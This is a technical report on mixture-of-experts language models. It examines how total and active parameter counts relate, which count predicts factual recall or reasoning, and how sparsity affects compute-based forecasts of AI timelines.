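Most of these figures come from the developers' own reports and announcements: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Kimi K3* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The counts for GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 come from NVIDIA's labels for its competitors' models, and those for Qwen3-235B come from Moonshot. The figures for Nemotron 3 Super come from *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on it. Epoch AI gives Mixtral's total and says that 2 of its 8 experts run, so its ratio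 must be below 4.

Counting rules also differ a little. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 3.2 billion active parameters for its model, or 3.6 billion with embeddings, so the ratio of total to active parameters is either 9.9 or 8.8.

### How well one count predicts the other

Fourteen of the models have a stated active count. On logarithmic axes, the best straight line through them is

N ≈ 8.1 × A^1.24,

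with both counts in billions. The typical error is a factor of 1.5, and the line explains 89% of the variation in the logarithm of the total.

That percentage makes the line look more useful than it is, because the active counts span a factor of more than 30, and almost any rule would get the difference between Nemotron 3 Nano and Kimi K3 roughly right. Among the eight models with between 32 and 55 billion active parameters, the active count explains only about 2% of the variation in the total. Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all activate about 50 billion parameters but store 550 billion, 1.05 trillion and 1.6 trillion. For a new model with 50 billion active parameters, the line gives a total of about 1 trillion, with a 95% range from 430 billion to 2.5 trillion.

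A fixed ratio does almost as well. The geometric mean of the 14 ratios is 18, and multiplying each active count by 18 also gives a typical error of about 1.5. The exponent of 1.24 suggests that larger models are sparser, but its 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 1.51, so the data are compatible with no trend. The interval is probably too narrow, because models from the same developer share a design and are not independent.

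Predicting in the other direction is slightly easier. Given the total, a fitted line predicts the active count with a typical error of 1.3.

### Adding the training budget

The table lists token counts for six models, so their training compute can be calculated as 6AD and used to test two methods from the scaling literature. The first is Nesov's rule, with a smooth curve through his two values for tokens per active parameter. The second is the Apple equation of Abnar and colleagues, solved for the active parameter count that gives the lowest loss at each model's total parameter count and training compute.

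| Model | Training FLOP | Active, Nesov's rule | Active, Apple equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 55B | 32B | 37B |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 45B | 36B | 32.6B |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 80B | 55B | 49B |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 45B | 22B | 13B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 90B | 34B | 55B |
| A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 37B | 27B | 33B |

Nesov's rule overestimates the active parameter count every time. It assumes that developers want the lowest loss for their training budget, but they also pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller active count makes each token cheaper, so they train smaller models for longer. A.X K2, whose developers say they followed scaling laws under a fixed compute budget, comes closest to the rule, with about 250 training tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has almost 2,500. DeepSeek trained its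 two V4 models on nearly the same number of tokens, even though one has almost four times as many active parameters as the other, so it evidently did not tune the token count to each model's size.

The Apple equation does better, with a typical error of 1.4. That is about as good as the line fitted to the totals alone, even though Abnar and colleagues fitted the equation to small experiments rather than to these models. It misses badly on two models, with an estimate far too low for Nemotron 3 Ultra and far too high for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table takes the total parameter count and the training compute as known, but a forecaster would have to predict both first.

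Training compute alone is a poor guide to a model's total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used about the same amount of compute, but Kimi K2 has 55% more parameters. Compute can also grow without changing either count. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot made the next version of its model by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. This roughly doubled the total training compute.

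### Time or developer

The ratio of total to active parameters has risen at some companies. It went from 18 to 33 between DeepSeek's two largest models, from 11 to 23 at Alibaba, and from under 4 to 16 and then 20 at Mistral AI. But it fell from 32 to 27 at Moonshot and stayed at 10 at NVIDIA. Across all 14 models, release date explains less than 3% of the variation in the ratio.

The developer matters more. Without NVIDIA's three models, the average ratio is 21 and the typical error of a fixed ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.4. NVIDIA was singled out after seeing the data, but its consistency is hard to attribute to chance. Raschka, who writes about language model design, notes that NVIDIA kept about 10% of parameters active while making Ultra more than four times as large as Super.

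In *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA aim for high accuracy per stored parameter as well as per FLOP, because memory reading limits how fast a model can respond. Their design, LatentMoE, compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts (to a quarter of its width in Super and Ultra) and expands the combined result afterwards. The experts' matrices shrink by the same factor, and NVIDIA uses the savings to add experts and run more of them per token. Elango and colleagues estimate that a standard expert model with about a trillion parameters would need 350 billion more to match LatentMoE's accuracy gain. This is a projection by the design's inventors, but it explains why a company might prefer a low ratio.

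Moonshot started from training loss when choosing the number of experts for K2. Its researchers ran small experiments with 8 active experts and varied the total. To reach a loss of 1.5, 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much training compute as 384, and 256 needed 1.15 times as much. The loss was still falling at 512 experts, but the researchers chose 384 because more experts make the infrastructure more complex. The 1.69-fold saving is smaller than the Apple plots suggest, where going from a ratio of 8 to 30 halves the compute.

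K2's active count fell because Moonshot used half as many attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) as DeepSeek-V3. At 128,000 tokens of context, the full number would have raised the computation for running the model by 83%, and in small tests, doubling the heads had lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2%. K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and 13% fewer active ones.

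Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, says the company made the model sparser again and describes routing and optimisation as first-order challenges at that level of sparsity. K3 is sparser by expert count, since it runs 16 of 896 experts where K2 runs 8 of 384. But its ratio of total to active parameters is lower, because many more of its parameters are used for every token. K3 adopted a version of LatentMoE, and solving for the always-active part from the published counts gives about 55 billion parameters, against 11 billion in K2. Nemotron 3 Ultra shows the same effect, with a total-to-active ratio of 23 by experts (512 / 22) but 10 by parameters. A forecaster who reads "higher sparsity" in an announcement therefore can't assume that the ratio of total to active parameters has risen.

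According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, Moonshot made K3 so large because it thought pre-training had to catch up after open developers had focused on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters. The company more than tripled the active count and raised the total by a factor of 2.7. This fits Nesov's argument that developers with more compute will activate a larger share of their parameters, but DeepSeek activated a smaller share in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 2.4 times DeepSeek-V3's total and only 1.3 times its active count. Moonshot claims that K3 converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That figure includes the effects of changes to attention, data and training methods as well as to the expert layers, so it can't be used as a compute multiplier for sparsity.

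DeepSeek designed V4 mainly to process very long contexts efficiently, and its solution makes active parameters a less reliable guide to computation. V4-Pro has more active parameters than the earlier V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as many FLOP per token, because its attention layers compress what they store about earlier tokens. At that length, the estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter would rank the two models in the wrong order.

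### Guesses about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose neither count for their leading models, so outsiders estimate them from speed and price. Epoch AI used this method to guess that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have far fewer parameters than GPT-4, whose own size is known only from rumour.

Speed gives one number where two are needed. For fast decoding with short contexts, Epoch AI offers a rule for the size of the dense model that would be equally economical to run:

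dense equivalent = N × K^0.63 / E^0.44,

where K of E experts run for each token. Suppose that an outsider correctly infers a dense equivalent of 90 billion parameters. That could be a dense model of 90 billion, a model with about 145 billion that runs 2 of 8 experts, or one with about 225 billion that runs 1 of 8. The active count would be 90 billion in the first case and could be as low as 28 billion in the last.

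Outsiders could in principle estimate the two counts separately from a model's input price and output speed, since the price depends mostly on active parameters and the speed more on total parameters. But they don't know the company's profit margin, its chips, how many requests it groups together, how many bits it uses per parameter or how many tokens the model drafts ahead.

Open models show how large the resulting errors can be, because their true sizes are public. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Mistral AI charges $0.70 and $2.10 for Mistral Large 4. Scaling Mistral's active parameter count by the ratio of input prices, and its total count by the ratio of output prices, gives an estimate for K3 of 223 billion active parameters and 7.5 trillion in total. Both estimates are more than twice the real figures.

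Speed can be just as misleading about a model's size. On the same type of chip and with 4-bit weights, NVIDIA measured Nemotron 3 Ultra's maximum output at 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen 3.5. Ultra has the most active parameters of the four and more total parameters than Qwen 3.5, though someone judging by speed alone would take it for the smallest. Most of Ultra's layers that combine information across tokens use a method that needs less computation than attention, and NVIDIA ran it on different software from the others, so, as Raschka notes, the test compares whole systems.

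Data from open models don't settle the total parameter counts of the largest closed ones. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion in total, assuming a ratio of 8. With the same active count, the average open-model ratio of 18 gives a total of 23 trillion, and the fitted line gives 58 trillion, which is more than twice what Nesov thinks current hardware can serve at an acceptable speed. All three totals are guesses, and the one from the fitted line is the least reliable because the assumed active count is 12 times that of the largest model used to fit the line.

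## Which count predicts capability

The scaling laws described so far predict training loss, but a forecast of AI has to predict what a model can do. One model may recall more facts than another with the same loss but be worse at working through a problem.

A common hypothesis is that total parameters store a model's knowledge, while active parameters and the number of layers determine how well it reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the claim about knowledge in its account of Mixtral 8x7B, an expert model with 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones.

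The reasoning behind the hypothesis is that a fact can be stored in a single expert, so the model can retrieve it without running the others. But a chain of inferences has to pass through the layers that every token goes through, and idle experts don't add layers or widen the vector that represents the token.

### Knowledge follows the total

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis with proofs, artificial tasks and language models. One proof concerns pure memorisation, in which a one-layer model must learn n random sequences, each with an arbitrary label of plus or minus one. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels, so a dense model needs roughly n parameters to represent them all. An expert model can divide the sequences among K experts, so that each memorises only n / K of them. For token vectors of width m, the best K is √(n / m), and the active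 count then grows with √(n × m) instead of n. With a million sequences and a width of 100, the expert model still needs about a million parameters in total, but only about 20,000 are active, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Researchers trained 12-layer models on invented phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries. The largest phone book that a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One sparse expert model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

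The same pattern appeared in language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, trained on about 65 billion tokens. On five benchmarks of factual questions, expert models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameter count, although they used far fewer parameters per token. The training text included three copies of the benchmarks' training questions, so the test was designed to reward recall.

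*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares factual recall with parameter counts in much larger, released models. Across 41 open expert models, the total count explains 67% of the variation in recall, while the active count explains 41%. Accuracy rises by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total parameters, in both dense and expert models. An expert model scores 2 to 4 points higher than a dense model with the same total.

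The 41% may overstate the role of active parameters. Total and active counts tend to rise together in released models, so the active count would partly predict recall even if it had no effect of its own. Recall can also be used to estimate a model's total parameter count. In tests on the 41 models, half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.6 of the true size, which makes recall a useful check on guesses based on speed and price about the size of closed models.

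### Reasoning depends on more than the total

For reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues studied a small graph problem in which a model receives a list of connections between points and must determine whether two given points share a neighbour. They proved that a one-layer dense model can solve it if its vectors are as wide as the number of points, but that a much narrower model can't, however many experts it has. The attention block has to compress the information about both points into one vector before any expert processes it, and no expert can recover the lost information.

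At an equal total parameter count, a model with more experts has narrower vectors. With 64 experts, the width is about an eighth of the dense model's. However, the proof covers a single layer that produces its answer immediately, while real models have dozens of layers and can write down intermediate steps.

In the matching experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on a million examples of finding the shortest path through a graph. For graphs with 50 points, extra experts helped little, and accuracy followed the active parameter count. But every expert model had the same depth and ran two experts per token, so the active count could rise only if the model's vectors became wider. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of active parameters from that of width.

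In their language models, expert models did worse on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks than dense models with the same total parameter count. This comparison favours the dense models, which used much more compute because all the models trained on the same number of tokens. When Li and colleagues equalised training compute as well as total parameters, their best expert models beat dense ones on downstream tasks as well as on loss. A sparse model may therefore reason less well than a dense model of equal size, but no worse for the compute it uses.

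A forecaster who has predicted a model's loss also needs to know whether sparsity affects how capable a model with that loss will be. Abnar and colleagues examined this in the models from their scaling experiments, which were trained with up to 10²¹ FLOP and no reinforcement learning. They tested each model after giving it a few worked examples of the task. In language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, the error rate followed the pre-training loss at every level of sparsity. In reading comprehension, however, sparser models made more errors than denser ones with the same loss. The answers in reading comprehension tasks are usually in the passage, so stored facts help less. The researchers suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token, but they hadn't tested this, and they described the denser models' advantage as slight.

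Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a larger effect in mathematics. They trained 16-layer expert models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. The largest had at least 50 billion total parameters. As they added experts, the training loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, kept rising. But performance on Python programming and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved up to a point and then got worse.

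The number of experts run per token and the number of training tokens per *total* parameter accounted for most of the pattern. At the same training loss, models that ran more experts per token did better at mathematics. Mathematics scores also peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues think that in larger models each expert is trained on too few tokens to learn anything but facts. They add that with a larger training set, the best design could be sparser.

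Nakamura and colleagues' result seems to contradict *Mixture of Parrots*, in which Jelassi and colleagues found that dense and expert models with equal loss were about equally good at reasoning. The number of training tokens may explain the difference. Even the largest model in *Mixture of Parrots* was trained on about 30 tokens per total parameter, so none reached the range in which Nakamura and colleagues saw extra experts do harm.

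By this measure, several of the open models discussed earlier are close to the peak. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 21, Kimi K2 on 15 and A.X K2 on 12. This may be a coincidence, and nobody has shown that the peak stays at 20 for models this large. The 2026 model in Nesov's forecast would train on 16 tokens per total parameter, but his 2028 model would train on fewer than 2, even counting repeated data. If the peak does stay at 20, the 2028 model would have far more experts than it could train well for reasoning.

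Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could remove the disadvantage. They trained the models on GSM8K problems for 105 steps with GRPO, a method that rewards answers that are better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Accuracy rose, but the models with too many experts remained behind. Letting each model answer each problem 128 times and taking the most common answer didn't close the gap either, though the gap narrowed for models that ran eight experts per token and widened for those that ran two. When they removed the GSM8K-like problems from the pre-training data, the pattern stayed the same before reinforcement learning but changed somewhat after it. This training was much lighter than the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models, so it can't show that sparsity limits those models in the same way.

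Papers disagree about which benchmarks test knowledge and which test reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a reasoning task, Nakamura and colleagues as memorisation, and Abnar and colleagues as language understanding. Abnar and colleagues classify the ARC science questions as world knowledge, and Jelassi and colleagues as commonsense reasoning. These differences probably explain why one team found that expert models score higher on knowledge tasks than dense models with the same loss and the other found no difference. The hypothesis is better supported for clear cases, such as trivia and multi-step mathematics, than for the many benchmarks that need both knowledge and reasoning.

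*Think Fast* (2026) offers evidence about depth by measuring how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Expert models in the study activate only 3 to 20% of their parameters but have about as many layers as dense models. Task length increases with the number of layers at almost the same rate in both groups, but at any given depth, dense models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Depth therefore seems to matter for reasoning in a single pass, but it isn't the only factor. The active parameter count is hard to judge from the same data because only four models lie on the frontier of best performance for their active size.

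### Converting to an equivalent dense model

Many people would like to replace the two counts with one, the size of a dense model that would perform equally well. The most popular rule is the geometric mean,

dense equivalent = √(N × A),

where N is the total and A the active count. Recall's *Stanford CS25*, a summary of a lecture on Mixtral, describes it as a good rule of thumb for a model's capabilities. A close relative appears in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). That rule counts the always-active parameters in full and multiplies the parameters of the expert pool by √(K / E), where K of E experts run. If a model consisted only of experts, the two rules would give the same number. For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean gives 158 billion and the second rule about 132 billion. The paper supports its rule only with the intuition that extra experts add capacity at a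 diminishing rate.

Scaling laws give a more careful estimate. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) fits one law to more than 280 runs of dense and expert models, so a forecaster can predict an expert model's loss and solve for the dense model with the same loss. Forecasters can use the Apple and Amazon equations the same way. The table compares the results from these equations, and two reported comparisons between real models, with the geometric mean. In the rows from equations, the dense model trains on the same number of tokens as the expert model.

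| Comparison | Active | Total | Geometric mean | Dense model with equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Amazon equations, ratio of 8 | 0.41B | 3.3B | 1.2B | 1.7B |
| Apple and Amazon equations, ratio of 30 | 0.35B | 10.5B | 1.9B | 2.7–3.0B |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.5B | 16B | 6.3B | 7B |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13B | 47B | 25B | 70B |

The best support for the rule comes from DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model. Li and colleagues report that it performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same amount of data. The equations put the dense equivalent at about 1.4 to 1.6 times the geometric mean. Mixtral's result is much less informative. Its dense counterpart, Llama 2, came from another company, so the comparison mixes the effect of sparsity with differences in data and training.

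The equations diverge at larger scale. For DeepSeek-V3, the Amazon equation gives a dense equivalent of about 150 billion parameters, close to the geometric mean. The Apple equation gives 2.5 trillion, almost four times the number of parameters the model stores, which is hardly credible. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a controlled test at very small scale, places the dense equivalent between the active and total counts. An expert model with 85 million parameters eventually beat a dense model with the same computation per token but clearly lost to a dense model with the same total parameter count. This result is consistent with almost any rule for estimating a dense equivalent.

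The evidence therefore supports the geometric mean as a rough estimate of loss, but two models with the same mean may not have the same abilities.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 720B | 240B |
| Active parameters | 20B | 60B |
| Total-to-active ratio | 36 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 120B | 120B |
| Dense equivalent by loss, Amazon equation | 106B | 131B |
| Computation per token, when running | 40 billion FLOP | 120 billion FLOP |

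P and Q have fairly similar loss. But P stores three times as many parameters, and the trend in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* implies that it would score about 7 percentage points higher on factual recall. Q does three times as much computation per token, so the work on mathematics suggests that it would do better on multi-step problems, at least when both models must answer briefly.

A more flexible rule is A × r^w, where A is the active count, r is the total-to-active ratio, and w depends on the task. A w of 0 gives the active count, 0.5 gives the geometric mean of the active and total counts, and 1 gives the total. The equations imply a w of 0.6 to 0.7 for loss in small models. For factual recall, w is close to 1. For hard reasoning, w seems to be lower and may turn negative once adding experts hurts performance, but nobody has measured it in large models.

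Even with the right w, the two counts wouldn't be enough to predict capability, because design also matters. Elango and colleagues compared an ordinary expert model with their LatentMoE design, each with 95 billion total parameters and 8 billion active ones, and LatentMoE was more accurate on every task. They attribute quality largely to the number of experts that run for each token multiplied by the inner width of each expert. A designer can raise that product without changing either parameter count.

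### Computation per task

All these rules compare models token by token. A reasoning model, which has learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, can choose how many tokens to spend on a problem. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the cost of each token as 2 FLOP per active parameter, so the cost of a task is about

2 × A × T,

where T is the number of tokens processed. This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. If model Q solves a problem in 10,000 tokens, it uses 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Model P could write 30,000 tokens for the same amount of computation.

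Written steps also relax the limits on reasoning in a single pass. Every new token goes through all the layers again and can build on what the model has already written, so the number of sequential steps no longer depends on the number of layers alone. The proof about shared neighbours doesn't apply to a model that writes out its steps.

Abnar and colleagues tested whether expert models gain more from writing longer answers than dense models do. They gave ten solved GSM8K problems as examples to dense Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and to one expert model from the same family. They rewrote the example solutions at different lengths, which led the models to write shorter or longer answers, up to about 70 words on average. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with answer length. Each extra word raised accuracy more in the expert model than in dense models with a similar number of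 active parameters.

This is suggestive, but it rests on a single expert model. Larger dense models also gained more per word than smaller ones, so an expert model that behaves like a dense model with somewhat more parameters than the expert model's active count would show the same steeper slope, even if sparsity itself did not cause it.

The experiment also shows that tokens and parameters aren't interchangeable. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 20% of the problems when its answers were shortest. The smallest model solved only 5% when its answers were longest, although it used about two and a half times as much computation to generate them. Nakamura and colleagues also found no lasting improvement when they doubled the number of active experts in a trained model. These models had learned little about using extra computation. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning teaches a model to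 use it, but none of these experiments measured how far that can make up for a low active parameter count.

Longer reasoning also takes more time, and the chips must read three times as many weights from memory for model P as for model Q. If memory reading limits speed and the batches are large, P would take nine times as long as Q to generate three times as many tokens, even though both would perform the same number of operations. A low active count reduces the arithmetic needed for long reasoning, which can still be slow if the total count is high.

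### What one number leaves out

A forecast that maps one parameter count to capability assumes the total-to-active ratio and the length of reasoning stay the same, but both have changed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that total parameters have recently grown faster than active ones within the same model families. Between Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen 3.5, the total rose by 69% while the active count fell by 23%. The total predicts a clear improvement, the active count predicts a decline, and their geometric mean predicts the same gain as making a dense model 14% larger.

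The choice of count makes a large difference over several years. In Nesov's forecast, active parameters grow 6-fold between 2026 and 2028, total parameters 24-fold, and their geometric mean 12-fold. If the hypothesis holds, recall of facts should follow total parameters, and reasoning without written steps should grow more slowly. For reasoning models, a forecaster would also need to predict how many tokens they will use on each task, because the same model can solve harder problems when it uses more tokens to reason.

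## What sparsity does to compute-based timelines

How much sparse models affect a timeline depends on how the forecaster uses parameter count. Some forecasters treat a parameter count as the milestone, such as the number of synapses in the brain. Cotra used a parameter count to calculate how much training a transformative model would need. Many recent forecasters extrapolate compute and leave out parameter counts, and the likely gain from sparsity shifts their timelines by about a year or less.

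### Parameter counts in brain comparisons

A milestone stated in parameters has two dates, because total and active parameters reach it at different times. In Nesov's forecast, the largest model of 2028 has 240 trillion total parameters, more than the 100 trillion synapses at the low end of the range for a human brain. The active count is 48 trillion in 2031 and would pass 100 trillion in 2032 if it kept growing at its average rate for 2028 to 2031. Total parameters reach Cotra's central figure of 300 trillion in 2029, while active parameters would reach it in about 2034.

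Older brain comparisons avoided this ambiguity because their milestone was the speed of a computer, which doesn't depend on how many parameters a model stores. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all compared computer speed with the number of operations a brain performs per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each chose the late 2020s.

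Cotra also started from the brain's operations per second, but she converted them into a parameter count using a fixed ratio, and then into an amount of training data. With a total-to-active ratio of 8, her training requirement could be 5.3 times higher or up to 42 times lower, depending on what the model has to match and whether total or active parameters determine how much data it needs. Her forecast is therefore sensitive to sparsity, though less so than a forecast of when models will have as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

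### What the compute extrapolations assume

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, last updated in 2024, bases its compute requirement on an estimate of how much text a model would have to write before a human judge could reliably tell that text from an expert's. Epoch AI put this length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a range it chose with scientific papers in mind.

Compute enters the forecast through the model's excess loss, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss possible. An ideal judge gains evidence from each token in proportion to that gap, so halving the gap doubles the text the judge needs. Epoch AI assumed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal one. It then used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law for dense models to calculate how much compute would lower the excess loss enough. Under that law, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much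 compute.

The law contains a parameter count and a token count, but the forecaster uses the best combination of the two for each compute budget, so the requirement can be stated in effective FLOP alone. Epoch AI estimates the effective FLOP available each year by multiplying spending on a training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when this product exceeds the requirement. The default settings give a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 90% by 2084.

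Epoch AI took its rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision, where efficiency had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. It adjusted the rate for differences between vision models and potentially transformative ones, and capped the total gain, with a median cap of about five orders of magnitude. Sparsity can affect the result only through this rate and cap.

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasting model several times a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it to predict when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, then estimate how much of it an automated coder needs by extrapolating one of three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers,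 the leading company's revenue, or the length of coding tasks AI can complete.

They also give a simplified version of the programmer trend. In Kokotajlo's central estimates, AI doubles programmers' speed today, the speedup minus one doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. This calculation uses neither parameter count nor training compute.

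In the full model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and software research adds further points. The model has no separate limit on data, because Lifland and colleagues assume that data improves in proportion to algorithms. They call the idea that a single number, training compute, can determine capability "increasingly fraught". Sparsity is one reason to agree, since two models with the same training compute can have very different parameter counts.

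### Sparsity as algorithmic progress

Training compute estimates include only active parameters. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 10²⁷ FLOP, then uses the same amount to train a sparse model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. The sparse model has a lower loss. If a dense model would have needed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to reach that loss, the forecaster records no growth in training compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

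Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Both measures also include the effects of any unmeasured inputs.

Compute-based timelines count some of the gains from added memory as algorithmic progress. In the Apple equation, the best model with a ratio of 8 stores about five times as many parameters as the best dense model with the same training compute. Researchers had to invent expert layers, but a company that already uses them can raise the ratio further by installing hardware with more memory. Nesov forecasts that the ratio will rise from 8 to 30 in 2028 because he expects larger server racks. If those racks were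 delayed, the timelines would show slower algorithmic progress.

Forecasts that explain algorithmic progress by research effort have a weakness in that they don't account for how large a model a company can serve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, makes the rate of progress depend on the compute available for experiments and on how much harder new ideas become to find.

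### Converting a multiplier into years

A compute multiplier can be expressed as the time that training compute would take to grow by the same factor. For a multiplier m and yearly growth g, that is

years = log m / log g.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The scaling plots of Abnar and colleagues suggest multipliers of about 3 at a ratio of 8 and 6 at a ratio of 30.

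| Yearly growth in training compute | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 6 | Step from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0.6 years | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |
| 5x (trend since 2020) | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |
| 4x | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 3.6x (training runs stop getting longer) | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 2.5x (growth in AI computing power sold) | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |

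The last two rows describe possible slowdowns. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and argued that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, companies would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 a year to 3.6. Epoch AI also expects the top companies to use a larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, which would tie their growth more closely to chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The training budgets in Nesov's forecast imply a similar slowdown, with compute growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year between 2026 and 2031. At that rate, the step from 3 to 6 equals 0.7 years of growth.

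The forecast date usually moves by less than the table suggests, because algorithms also improve as compute grows. If algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows fivefold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. An unexpected multiplier of 3 then brings the date forward by 0.4 years, and a multiplier of 6 by 0.7 years. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

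The multiplier is much less certain at the scale of real training runs. At 10²⁴ FLOP and a ratio of 8, the Apple equation gives an implausible multiplier of 46, which would be worth 2.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year. The Amazon equation gives 2.7, which would be worth only 0.6 years.

### One-off gains and steady rates

Replacing a dense model with a sparse one gives a one-time gain. A forecaster who averages that gain over a few years and extrapolates the average assumes that the gain will recur.

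Suppose developers moved from dense models to a ratio of 8 over three years in which algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. Efficiency rose by a factor of 27. Sparsity contributed a factor of 3, and all other innovations contributed a factor of 9, or about 2.1 a year. If the ratio then stays at 8 and the other innovations continue at the same pace, efficiency will rise 39-fold over the next five years. A forecaster who extrapolated the old rate would predict a 243-fold rise. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a milestone this forecaster expected in five years would arrive about nine months late.

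For sparsity to keep contributing at the old rate, the ratio of total to active parameters would have to double every year, from 8 in 2026 to 256 in 2031, because the multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the ratio. With Nesov's 48 trillion active parameters for 2031, a ratio of 256 means about 12,000 trillion total parameters, four times what he thinks the hardware could serve at an acceptable speed.

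Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which innovations had made language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, with up to 29 million parameters, and extrapolated the difference between the two to the typical compute budget of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP.

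| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other changes, including expert layers | 2.6x | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360x | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues did not test expert layers but estimated from earlier studies that they give at most a twofold gain, which would be less than a tenth of the total on a logarithmic scale. That seems low compared with the scaling experiments, which suggest a gain of 3 or more at a ratio of 8. One of their sources, the comparison by Li and colleagues, held total parameters fixed and so left out the benefit of storing more of them. The Gundlach study also stops in 2023, before developers adopted ratios near 20 or 30.

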